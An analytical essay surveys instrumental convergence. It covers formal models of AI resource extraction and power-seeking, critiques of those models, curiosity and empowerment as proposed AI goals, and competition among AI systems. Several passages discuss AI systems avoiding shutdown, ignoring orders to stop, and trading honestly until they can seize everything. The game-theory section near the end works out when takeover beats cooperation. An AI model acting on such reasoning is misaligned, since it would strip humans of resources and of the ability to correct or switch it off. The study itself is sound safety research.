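These arguments were informal until Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put part of them into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can take. Actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it gets from the final state of each region. It is *indifferent* to a region if every possible state of that region gives it the same utility.

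Take a region to which the agent is indifferent, and let u be the most utility it can get from all the other regions without any resources from this one. Suppose also that

- the agent can take resources from the region by a series of actions that pays for itself, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy that went into making it;
- these resources are enough to carry out some plan in the other regions; and
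- that plan gives the agent more than u.

Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A strategy that takes nothing from the region gets at most u elsewhere. The plan gets more than u elsewhere, and the region contributes the same amount either way, so taking nothing can't be optimal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend this to an agent that cares slightly about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ by Δ in the agent's utility, the agent still takes resources whenever the plan is worth more than u + Δ.

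Suppose a region holds 10 units of resources and extracting them uses 3 units. Stripping the region gives the system a net gain of 7, so the system will leave the region intact only if doing so is worth more than 7 to it. A system that is indifferent to the region will strip it, and so will one that values leaving it intact at 2.

Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful systems will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance isn't enough. A system that can take 1,000 units of resources from the asteroid belt can still gain another 7 from the region where humans live. Anyone who expects it to leave that region alone has to show that extraction there would use more resources than it yields. This seems hard to show for the Earth, where a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules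 of chemical energy in living matter. At most, a shortage of equipment might make the system start with the asteroids and extract the Earth's resources later.

They apply the same test to trade. Waser had argued that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because cooperation also helps with almost any goal. Their model does produce cooperation, but only while it pays better than force. Suppose the humans in the region offer the system 8 units in trade, on condition that it leaves everything else alone:

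| Cost of extraction | Net gain from taking the region | What an indifferent system does without the offer | What it does with the offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | −2 | leaves the region alone | trades |
| 3 | 7 | takes the region | trades |
| 1 | 9 | takes the region | takes the region |

Better technology makes it easier to take resources from others instead of trading for them, and a self-improving system keeps getting better technology. It could therefore trade honestly for years and then stop, even if its goals never changed.

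The theorem shows only that the agent takes something. To show how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives each region a weight.

Suppose the human region is 0110, which is how the humans want it, and the only other region is 0000. If the agent is indifferent to the human region, it burns all four bits there and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. If it left the human region alone, it would have to burn two of the 0s in the other region to flip the remaining two, and would end up with two 1s there instead of four.

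It doesn't help the humans much if the agent cares about their region. If a 1 there counts twice as much as a 1 elsewhere, the agent burns bits in the other region to turn the humans' 0110 into 1111. The humans keep all their bits but lose the pattern they liked. To be safe in this world, they need an agent that cares about the same things they do.

The model assumes an agent that always finds the best possible plan, which no real system can do. The agent is also separate from the universe it acts on, so the model handles self-preservation and better thinking only crudely. The model supports the claim about resources much better than the rest of the list.

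### Why random goals favor keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what most possible goals have in common. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state.

A robot is at a fork. Going left takes it into a room it can never leave. Going right takes it to a hallway with three rooms, and it can enter any one and stay there forever. The robot knows how rewarding each room is and cares only about its long-run average reward. An observer doesn't know the rewards and assumes that each is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. To the observer, each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best. Three of them are on the right, so the robot goes right with probability 3/4.

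The robot goes right because the best room is usually there, and it doesn't have to value having a choice. If it optimized only for its next step, it would have no tendency to go right, since each direction leads to one next state.

Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume that rewards are independent. They start with any reward function, for example 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four rooms, and consider every way of shuffling these numbers among the states. In the example there are 24 ways, with the 4 on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. In general, suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabeled copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining options. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any starting reward function, at least as many shufflings favor the larger set as the smaller one. This is what they mean when they say "most" reward functions favor it.

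They apply the result to shutdown, which their models usually represent as a single state that leads nowhere else. An agent that avoids this state can reach many others, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. They show that the player in the video game Pac-Man tends to avoid the ghosts even if random rewards replace the usual score.

They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, over a range of possible goals. As a formula, power is (1 − γ)/γ × E[V − R]. Here γ is the discount factor from the previous section, V is the value of the best the agent can do from the state, R is the reward for being in the state now, and E is the average over goals. The fraction in front keeps the number from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a room without an exit has a power of 1/2.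 A choice between two such rooms has a power of 2/3, and the hallway with three has 3/4. (It is a coincidence that this equals the probability in the example.)

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe. They conjecture but don't prove that patient agents will also gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Some of the tendencies they find are reassuring. For example, a robot crossing a room that contains a vase tends not to break the vase right away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

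### What critics say the theorems leave out

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think that seeking power is one of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this would lead a system to disempower humanity. Disempowering humanity might close off options, for example by leaving the system with fewer agents to interact with. This is a fair point, but it applies only to systems that have some use for the options humans provide.

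Thorstad himself objects that people move too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI systems are likely to cause a catastrophe, someone would have to show that the systems want power so much that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it. He points out that power in Turner and colleagues' sense only puts an agent in a good position to achieve its goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

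Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behavior by counting the states it can reach. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the robot's hallway leads to 3 rooms, random rewards favor Dreamland 97% of the time. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would enter it. Thorstad argues that if this reasoning is sound, designers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. But if a clever agent would see that counting sheep is hardly different from being off, we can predict little from the number of states, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

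His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and everything else at most 2 will shut itself down, even though most shufflings of its values would make it do something else.

These objections seriously weaken the shutdown argument, because developers don't choose rewards at random. Training favors some goals over others, and we can't tell which from the theorem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on counting goals. A paperclip maximizer needs metal whether its goal is common or rare. Thorstad's point about the bank does apply to their model, but the model can represent a scruple against robbing people as a large Δ, and an agent with a large enough Δ leaves the region alone. The region's safety then depends on the agent's final goals, which instrumental convergence doesn't determine.

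*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a reply to Gallow and Thorstad, describes their arguments as mainly negative. They don't claim to have a comprehensive case that AI systems won't seek power. On this reading, they establish that nobody yet has a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is a convergent goal, or a formal proof of it. That seems about right. It matters less here than in the debate about catastrophe, because even if Gallow and Thorstad are right about everything, they have removed a reason to fear AI systems without showing that those systems would have any reason to value friendship or beauty.

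### Universal instrumental values

Tim Tyler and Roko Mijic, who both wrote about AI online, called these shared goals "universal instrumental values". Mijic also suggested that a system could adopt them as final values and pursue energy, knowledge and technology for their own sake.

The appeal of treating instrumental goals as ends is that nobody has to pick a goal. Human values look like an accident of one species' history, while any capable agent would see the use of more energy. Humans are also a precedent of sorts, because on this view some of their means have already become ends. People enjoy food, health and status for their own sake, although evolution favored these desires because they helped people's ancestors have descendants.

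Readers on LessWrong objected that this was a recipe for an unfriendly AI. A means pursued for its own sake benefits nobody. Suppose a system's only goal is to have as much energy as possible. It would surround the sun with collectors and fill battery after battery, but use them only to get more energy. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, it would leave something that somebody could use. But it would have no reason to hand any of it over, and humans would fare no better under the cost test, since it would seek the 7 units as much as any other system would.

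The proposal also doesn't avoid picking a goal. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as an average over possible goals, so someone has to decide which goals to include and how much each one counts. If the only goal in the average is to be switched off, being switched off gives the agent the most power. And if the robot in the hallway wanted power for its own sake, it would prefer not to enter any of the three rooms, because entering one would cut its power from 3/4 to 1/2. If it could wait in the hallway, it would stay there for ever.

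The comparison with evolution fails for a related reason. The means that evolution turned into ends were useful to a social animal with a body, whose children needed years of care, which is probably why people came to value friendship and play as well as food. A list of goals useful to every possible agent has to leave those out, because many possible agents have no use for them.

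## Whether curiosity would preserve a rich world

Curiosity is the shared goal that people most often expect to keep the future varied. An agent has to explore before it can know which actions work, so even a system that wants only paperclips has a reason to try new things. If it also loses interest in things once it can learn nothing more from them, it has something like boredom. Such a system might want to preserve a planet full of living things and people because it offers more to explore than a bare rock.

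Psychology supports the first part of this argument. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom helps an organism choose between exploitation (taking an action with known benefits) and exploration (trying something new in case it is better). Tim Tyler concludes that nobody needs to program boredom into an AI, because getting stuck in a repetitive task stops agents from reaching their goals, so a wide class of them will avoid it. He gives the example of a gold-mining agent that gets bored of unprofitable scientific research but never of digging holes, whereas most people would get bored of digging first.

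### When exploring stops paying

Yudkowsky replies in *Value is Fragile* that humans want steady novelty for its own sake, and that this is a peculiarity of how we evolved. He argues that an agent that explores only as a means to another goal will stop when exploring no longer helps, then use the best option it has found "over and over and over".

The usual model is the multi-armed bandit, which the LessWrong explainer *exploration exploitation problems* describes as a bank of slot machines with variable payoffs and a player with a limited number of attempts. Suppose each of 1,000 machines pays 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability, and the player has a million pulls. Trying every machine 100 times takes 100,000 pulls and estimates each payoff rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The player then spends the other 900,000 pulls, 90% of the total, on the machine that did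 best.

If the machines pay 0.5 on average and the chosen one pays 0.9, the player wins about 50,000 while exploring and 810,000 afterwards. A player who hated repetition and kept moving from machine to machine would win only about 500,000 in total.

A longer horizon makes the repetition worse:

| Total pulls | Pulls spent exploring | Share spent repeating one option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
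| 1 million | 100,000 | 90% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 99.99% |

A careful player with more pulls ahead would test each machine more times, because a wrong choice would lose more. But in the standard theory, the number of tests needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of pulls. If 100 tests per machine are right for a million pulls, about 150 are right for a billion, and exploration still takes up only 0.015% of the pulls.

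Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximizer to follow the same pattern. At first it would put a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As it found fewer improvements, it would shift resources from searching to production, using the most efficient method it knew. This would not bore it in Tyler's sense, because there would be nothing more useful to do.

Even a system that wanted novelty for its own sake might differ from humans about what counts as new. Yudkowsky points out that people don't get bored of breathing, but they do get bored of replaying one level of *Super Mario Brothers*, even if a few pixels change color. An AI that wanted never to make the same paperclip twice could add one atom to each new paperclip, though nobody else would be able to tell them apart.

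### If the options keep changing

Critics of the bandit argument say that real-world payoffs change, unlike those of the slot machines in the argument. When payoffs change, the player has to explore again. If they change completely every 200,000 pulls and a new search takes 100,000, the player spends half its time exploring, indefinitely. If they change every 10 million pulls, it spends only 1% of its time exploring.

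So a lot depends on how fast the world changes, and a powerful system could partly control that. It might move its factories somewhere sheltered from the weather, or remove whatever keeps disturbing them. People are less predictable than most things on Earth, so they are a source of both novelty and disturbance, and a system that explores only because it has to would prefer fewer surprises.

Another objection is that the options never run out. Mathematics has classes of problems that no single procedure can solve, so a system could always find something else to work on, but it would need a reason to do so. Suppose a paperclip factory will run for a billion days, and each day of research means a day without production. The first day of research permanently raises output by 1%, the second by half of 1%, the third by a third of 1%, and so on. For roughly the first 10 million days, each day of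 research would increase the factory's total output. That is more than 27,000 years, but only 1% of the time available. If each day's gain were half the previous day's, further research would stop increasing total output after 24 days.

If the gains from research never shrank, an AI would never have to stop doing it. Such gains are implausible for an AI that makes paperclips, since paperclips need metal and the supply is limited. They are more plausible for an AI with intelligent rivals, which might have to keep inventing things because its rivals do.

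Games show how variety can shrink as play improves. Chess players have recognizable styles, but computers have completely solved endgames with few pieces, and often no human can explain the perfect moves. The video game *Elden Ring* has many hours of varied challenges, but within months of its release players had found ways to finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by exploiting glitches. The universe may have no single winning strategy to find, but anyone who expects permanent variety still needs a reason to think that the best methods will keep changing.

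The critics are probably right that instrumental curiosity could last a long time and produce impressive science. One of them predicted that people could write far more interesting books about a paperclip maximizer's life than all the books humans have written so far. But the system would have no reason to keep people around to read them. It would also have no reason to keep a rainforest after learning what it needed from it, unless clearing the forest took more resources than it yielded.

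### Curiosity as a final goal

A system that valued learning for its own sake, like the child who loves dinosaurs in the LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful*, would keep learning after the knowledge stopped being useful. It might seem much more likely to keep the world interesting than a system that learned only what was useful.

The best-known formal version of this idea is in Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). His agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Each time it finds one, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. It learns to choose actions that lead to more of these rewards.

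Suppose the agent sees a string of 1,000 bits that looks random and takes 1,000 bits to store. If it then finds a 40-bit rule that generates the string, it saves 960 bits and gets a reward of 960. If it sees the same string again, it gets nothing. The agent soon gets bored with a dark room, which it can already predict, and with a screen of white noise, which has no rule to find. Newton's law of gravity is a major discovery on this account because one short formula replaces many separate facts about falling objects.

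Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest. To a particular observer, the most beautiful of several comparable things is the one with the shortest description. Interest is the rate at which a thing's description is getting shorter, so a beautiful thing is interesting only while the observer is still learning from it. He thinks this explains much of science, art, music and humor.

Rewarding compression progress is an improvement on rewarding surprise. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes an agent that is rewarded whenever its predictions are wrong. It stays in front of a television showing static, because static always surprises it. An agent rewarded for compression progress would leave, because it learns nothing from static.

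But it might not leave room for anything humans would find interesting. Schmidhuber presented his theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), covering the talk live, reported his point that the change in the number of saved bits matters more than the number itself. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with this goal would build a device that encrypts a regular stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

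Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the AI has the key, it can replace the whole record with the key and a short instruction such as "a million zeros, encrypted with this". This saves more than 999,000 bits, and the device can then repeat the process with another key. Real science takes much more work for each bit saved, and the AI can discover gravity only once. A system that wanted as much compression progress as possible would have good reason to cover the planet with these devices.

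The newer theory doesn't seem to rule this out. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are most interested in cases where a new object makes the system's existing data much shorter to describe, as a decryption key does. A designer could stop Yudkowsky's device by refusing to reward any discovery that works only once, but would have to think of every similar trick before the AI did.

In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber claims less for curiosity than this use of his theory does. He treats curiosity as a general aid to solving problems that come from outside, and argues for building it in because learning it from scratch would take too much computation. He also acknowledges ignoring the possibility that curiosity could be harmful and "kill the cat".

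Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a system that has to choose what to study before it knows what it will learn. They prove that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, and experiments with three kinds of simple program agreed with the theory. If expected progress halved with each decade without a breakthrough, a system that had learned nothing new about humans for a century would expect about a thousandth of the progress it had expected at the start, and might well move on to something else.

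They also doubt that humans and AI systems would find the same things interesting. What helps a human learn may not help an AI, because the two learn in different ways and start with different knowledge. They allow that all general intelligences might eventually agree on what is interesting, but don't think anyone can assume this of today's systems.

### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk has made curiosity the center of his plan for safe AI. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity", because humanity is much more interesting than its absence and Earth much more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

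His more recent statements repeat this idea. In early 2026 The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quoted him as saying that a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI is the safest kind and would "probably foster humanity". He also warned against teaching an AI to lie. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats* reports a post in which he described the goals of Grok, xAI's chatbot, as endless curiosity about deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty. The addition of beauty is welcome, but it again raises the question of whose taste to use, unless he means something like Schmidhuber's definition.

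In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander likes the thinking behind xAI's plan but argues that it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and use the other half as a control group. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

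It also matters which part of us the AI finds interesting. Alexander imagines an AI that decides fingerprints are the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans and food culture is trivial, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds people nutrient sludge. He adds that an AI might tire of humans after a thousand years and replace them with intelligent lizard-people.

Even if Musk is right that people are more interesting than rocks, a curious AI that controls the Earth might not preserve them, because it would have options besides preserving people or leaving the planet empty. Suppose it could learn 1 unit a year from an empty planet, 100 from one where people live as they like, and 5,000 from one turned into a laboratory that runs thousands of controlled simulations of human-like minds. A maximally curious AI would build the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection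 in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, where they say that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal because happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

A better argument for preservation than Musk's is that nobody knows in advance which questions will matter, and a civilization is hard to rebuild once dismantled. Archaeologists often leave part of a site undisturbed so that later researchers can study it with better methods. A curious AI might leave some humans alone for the same reason, especially if it thought that simulations would miss something or that captivity would change how people behave. This could be a strong reason to keep us, at least for a while.

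But an AI could have a reason to keep a specimen without having a reason to let it flourish. The seed vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen stores crop varieties at −18 °C, and would preserve them less well if it let them grow. An AI could keep scans of everyone, or one small town in its natural state, and use the rest of the Earth for something else. Even the people in the town would be safe only until the AI expected to learn more by interfering. If they caught a disease, the AI might be more curious about how it progressed than about whether they recovered.

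Human scientists sometimes protect what they study, and many come to love it. But they also have sympathy, laws and ethics committees, so we can't attribute their restraint to curiosity alone. To get the same restraint from an AI, its designers would have to give it some concern for the people it studies, which is the kind of moral choice Musk hoped to avoid.

Designers would also have to make the AI curious in the right way. Alexander says training rewards curious-looking behavior, which many different goals can produce. Suppose an AI searches the jungles of Guatemala for Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It might want to know where every atom in the solar system is, in which case it could eventually prefer an empty solar system because there would be nothing left to be unsure about. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, in which case it might stop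 people from having children because children would make things more complicated.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. This shows that asking for truthfulness doesn't guarantee it. It is weaker evidence of what a maximally curious AI would do, because the instruction was about which claims to make, and Grok is a chatbot that people can switch off and adjust. Alexander worries about losing that ability. He argues that Musk could tell an AI that follows orders to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began to dissect people, but an AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to listen.

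### Empowerment

Curiosity gives an AI no reason to care whether the people it studies can live as they choose. Another proposal makes that freedom the AI's goal and measures it using empowerment, a concept Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Roughly, an agent's empowerment is the number of different future states it can bring about within a given number of steps.

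If each action always leads to the same state, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of states the agent can reach. The robot in the hallway from the previous section can choose any of three rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Once it enters a room that it can't leave, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. More generally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about the state that follows. If the robot could only press a button that sent it to a random room, it could still end up in any of the three, but its empowerment would be 0 because it couldn't control which one. An agent looking for empowerment would therefore gain nothing from the static that fascinates an agent looking for surprises, because it can't control the static.

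An AI that maximized its own empowerment would be another version of the power-seeking agent in the previous section. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, proposed in 2022 that an AI should maximize the empowerment of humans instead. He starts from instrumental convergence, arguing that people want different things that are hard to write down, but more options help with nearly all of them in the long run. An AI could therefore help people without an accurate model of what they value. Cannell also thinks that much of what people value, including curiosity, status and fun, comes from a drive for empowerment, with sex and love for family among the main exceptions.

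This proposal handles Alexander's laboratory much better than curiosity does. Someone in a tank has very few options and someone who is dead has none, so the AI would have a strong reason to keep people alive and free. People could also use their freedom for things the AI's designers had never thought of. A world where billions of people have the means to do what they like would probably be varied.

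People often want to use up their options, even though this reduces their empowerment. Suppose a woman can choose among eight ways of spending the next ten years, which gives her 3 bits of empowerment. She decides to look after her dying father, which leaves her with two options, or 1 bit. An AI that cared only about empowerment would prefer that she didn't. Cannell could reply that many commitments create more options than they remove over a longer period. This is true of learning a trade or saving money, but much less true of caring for a dying parent, which she isn't doing to gain options.

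Someone must also decide which states count as different. A television with 1,024 channels gives its owner 10 bits, while the choice of whether to leave the house gives her only 1. Almost everyone would say the second choice matters more. To make the measure reflect this, its designers would have to give more weight to differences that people care about, which requires knowing something about human values. They would also have to decide what to do when one person's options reduce another's, as when two people want the same piece of land.

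Cannell's AI might still be much safer than a maximally curious one, because it has a reason to leave people in charge of their own lives. But self-improvement alone wouldn't produce such an AI, since a system has a reason to increase a human's options only if that human is useful to it or it already cares about humans.

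## Whether competition and cooperation produce human-like values

Human values, including care for others, came from natural selection, in which traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. Selection favored loving one's children and enjoying company only because both led to more descendants. If competition among AI systems worked in a similar way, the systems might develop something like human values without anyone designing them to.

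### How natural selection turned means into ends

An animal can't calculate how eating a particular berry will affect its number of grandchildren. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes how evolution instead gave organisms "vicarious selectors", Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that rule out bad actions before those actions can kill the organism. For example, poisonous berries often taste bitter. Animals that disliked the taste spat the berries out and lived, while the others were more likely to die. The dislike eventually became common, and it protects animals that know nothing about poison.

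Food, sex, status and company have a similar history. Each usually led to more descendants, and creatures that wanted them for their own sake did better than creatures that didn't care. People still want these things when the link to reproduction is broken. They drink diet soda, have sex with contraception, and visit friends who can do nothing for them. If these wants were purely instrumental, they would disappear in all three cases. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain how something useful comes to be wanted for its own sake.

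Evolution kept adding selectors without combining them into a single score. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and imagination, which came later, lets it avoid the thorn bush. Because the selectors work separately, someone can want both to eat cake and to lose weight. Heylighen thinks this separation is useful because one concern can limit another.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar explanation for kindness and tolerance in an essay on being "nicer than Clippy" (the paperclip maximizer). He thinks humans value these traits intrinsically in large part because, under some conditions, they helped the people and societies that had them.

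### What AI systems would need to go the same way

For AI systems to acquire final goals in this way, many systems would have to exist, and their traits would have to affect how widely they spread. Copying would have to be accurate enough to pass traits on but imperfect enough to produce new ones. The systems would also need limited foresight, because a creature that could calculate the effects of eating every berry would not need a sense of taste.

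AI models already form something like a population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, treats whole trained models as organisms and training within one model as closer to an organism's development. Models reproduce when developers fine-tune them, use them to train smaller models, or build the next generation from them.

Copying is more doubtful. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that an advanced AI might design immediate successors that have little in common with it. Suppose systems that keep promises are rare but leave twice as many successors as other systems, and each successor keeps the trait with probability q. A promise-keeping system then leaves 2q promise-keeping successors for every successor an ordinary system leaves. Despite this advantage, the trait spreads only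 if q is above a half.

Limited foresight may be the hardest condition for a superintelligent system to meet. If it can see that a good reputation brings in customers, it can be honest for that reason without having to enjoy it. But calculation takes time, so even a very capable system might rely on habits. Competition seems more likely to turn means into ends in systems that act mostly on habit than in ones that review their reasons at every step.

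Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of such competition in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

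In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but each output token (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. By the last round, it averaged 94% in the first and 10% in the second over ten runs.

Nobody told the agents how the market worked or how well they were doing. In the second market, an agent that used 310 tokens a round, about the average at the start, lost 210 units each time and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Prompts that led to short answers lasted longer, and short answers to problems with five-digit multiplication are usually wrong. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it might mean that the rewording itself favored careful answers.

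So competition can give AI systems habits that none of them chose, as it gave animals a dislike of bitter berries. This does not show that the agents came to *want* short answers, because only their prompts changed and the underlying model stayed the same. The second market did not reward accuracy, which fell only because longer answers tended to be more accurate. That is a bad sign for anyone who hopes competition will produce kindness, since kindness might also spread or disappear as a side effect of selection for something else.

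The outcome also depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, compare AI development to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers could select AI systems for similar traits. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that humans still set the benchmarks and control which systems reproduce. Dogs are an encouraging example because many seem to like people for more than the food, so breeding may again have turned a means into an end. But selection favors the traits people reward, so users who reward flattery will get AI systems that flatter them.

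In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich that AI will end up in such an environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to have complete control over how AI systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree that systems that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger. A self-improving AI that builds and releases its own successors would no longer be in a breeder scenario.

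### Whether every value gives way to survival

If AI systems did compete without human control, their values might all come to serve survival and growth. The writer Jamie Freestone thinks survival is the only final goal. In his view, anything that fails to keep itself going disappears, so a system will go on making paperclips only if this helps it survive. He thinks Bostrom and Omohundro have this backwards when they say that a system tries to survive so that it can make paperclips.

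His example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each bacterium releases a small amount of a chemical, and the bacteria glow only when a lot of it builds up around them, as happens when they crowd together inside the squid. The squid feeds them sugar, and their glow hides its outline from predators below. The bacteria glow at the right moment because doing so kept their ancestors alive, although it looks as if they have a goal.

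Freestone's argument gives good reason to expect that the systems that last will behave in ways that help them last, but it is a much weaker guide to what they value. A paperclip maximizer that guards its power supply because making paperclips takes power is as likely to survive as a system that values survival for its own sake. Selection acts on behavior, so it can't favor one over the other while they behave alike.

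A system that can reason about survival could therefore have any final goal and still compete as hard as any other. Suppose one AI only wants to grow and another wants a universe full of friendship. If the second spends its resources on friendship straight away, the first will overtake it. The second can foresee this, grow as fast as it can, and pursue friendship later.

Competition among self-improving systems could go at least three ways. One system might improve so quickly that it has no rivals, in which case competition ends and the future depends on that system's goal. Alternatively, power might be spread over many systems that can each build successors with exactly their own goals, so the mix of goals stays much as it was at the start. Or successors might never quite share their makers' goals, and competition would keep favoring some of the resulting values over others.

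If it is hard to build successors with the intended values, competition favors systems that don't care what their descendants value. A system that wants its successors to value friendship must check that they do. Suppose checking slows its growth from 10% a round to 8%, while a rival accepts any successor that works and grows at the full 10%. After 100 rounds the rival lineage is about six times as large as the careful one, and after 500 it is nearly 10,000 times as large. The rival lineage probably hasn't kept its original goal either, since it never checked.

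Checking successors carefully might not be that much of a disadvantage. A system that checked one successor thoroughly and then made a million exact copies would spend very little effort per copy. Careful systems could also agree to hold back careless ones. But checking would probably take the most effort when a successor had a completely new design, and a new design might also bring the largest gains in ability.

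Even a system that keeps its goal may never act on it. If the friendship-loving AI waits until it is safe from rivals, and there are always rivals, it will still be waiting in a billion years. It would then be hard to distinguish from the AI that only wanted to grow. An AI can compete just as hard whatever its goal, but the goal makes a difference only if the competition ends or leaves it with spare resources.

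Biological competition has usually left organisms with some surplus resources, or at least allowed many ways to survive. Over hundreds of millions of years, it has produced whales, orchids and people who make music. The best strategy for one competitor depends on what the others do, so there may be several stable outcomes, and which one occurs can depend on history. This offers some hope for a varied future, though most of those outcomes would have little to do with human values.

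Competition can also make systems nastier than survival alone would require. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that selection on relative performance can favor undesirable dispositions, since one agent's loss is another's gain. Suppose two systems each score 10, and one gives up 1 point to make the other lose 5. It now leads 9 to 5, so a contest that keeps only the leader favors spite, even though both are worse off.

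### Cooperation as a source of fairness

Competitors often do better by cooperating, which is the main reason to hope that competition produces something like fairness. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two systems each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

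Now suppose they play forever, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. As before, γ is the weight a system puts on the next round compared with this one. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + ..., or 3/(1 − γ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5.

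| Weight on the next round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 |

A self-improving system might plan far ahead, so it could easily meet this condition. But the threat of retaliation deters it only if the other player can still retaliate. Suppose the system can seize everything permanently and get a net v points a round. Seizure is then worth v/(1 − γ) and cooperation 3/(1 − γ). The weight on the future cancels out, so cooperation is worth more only if v is less than 3.

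Patience can even make seizure the better choice. Suppose seizure brings in 5 points a round, but the system loses 30 points once in the takeover. If γ is 0.9, seizure is worth 50 − 30 = 20, which is less than the 30 from cooperating. If γ is 0.99, seizure is worth 500 − 30 = 470, and cooperating is worth only 300. The more patient system attacks because the extra points from later rounds count for enough to outweigh the one-time loss.

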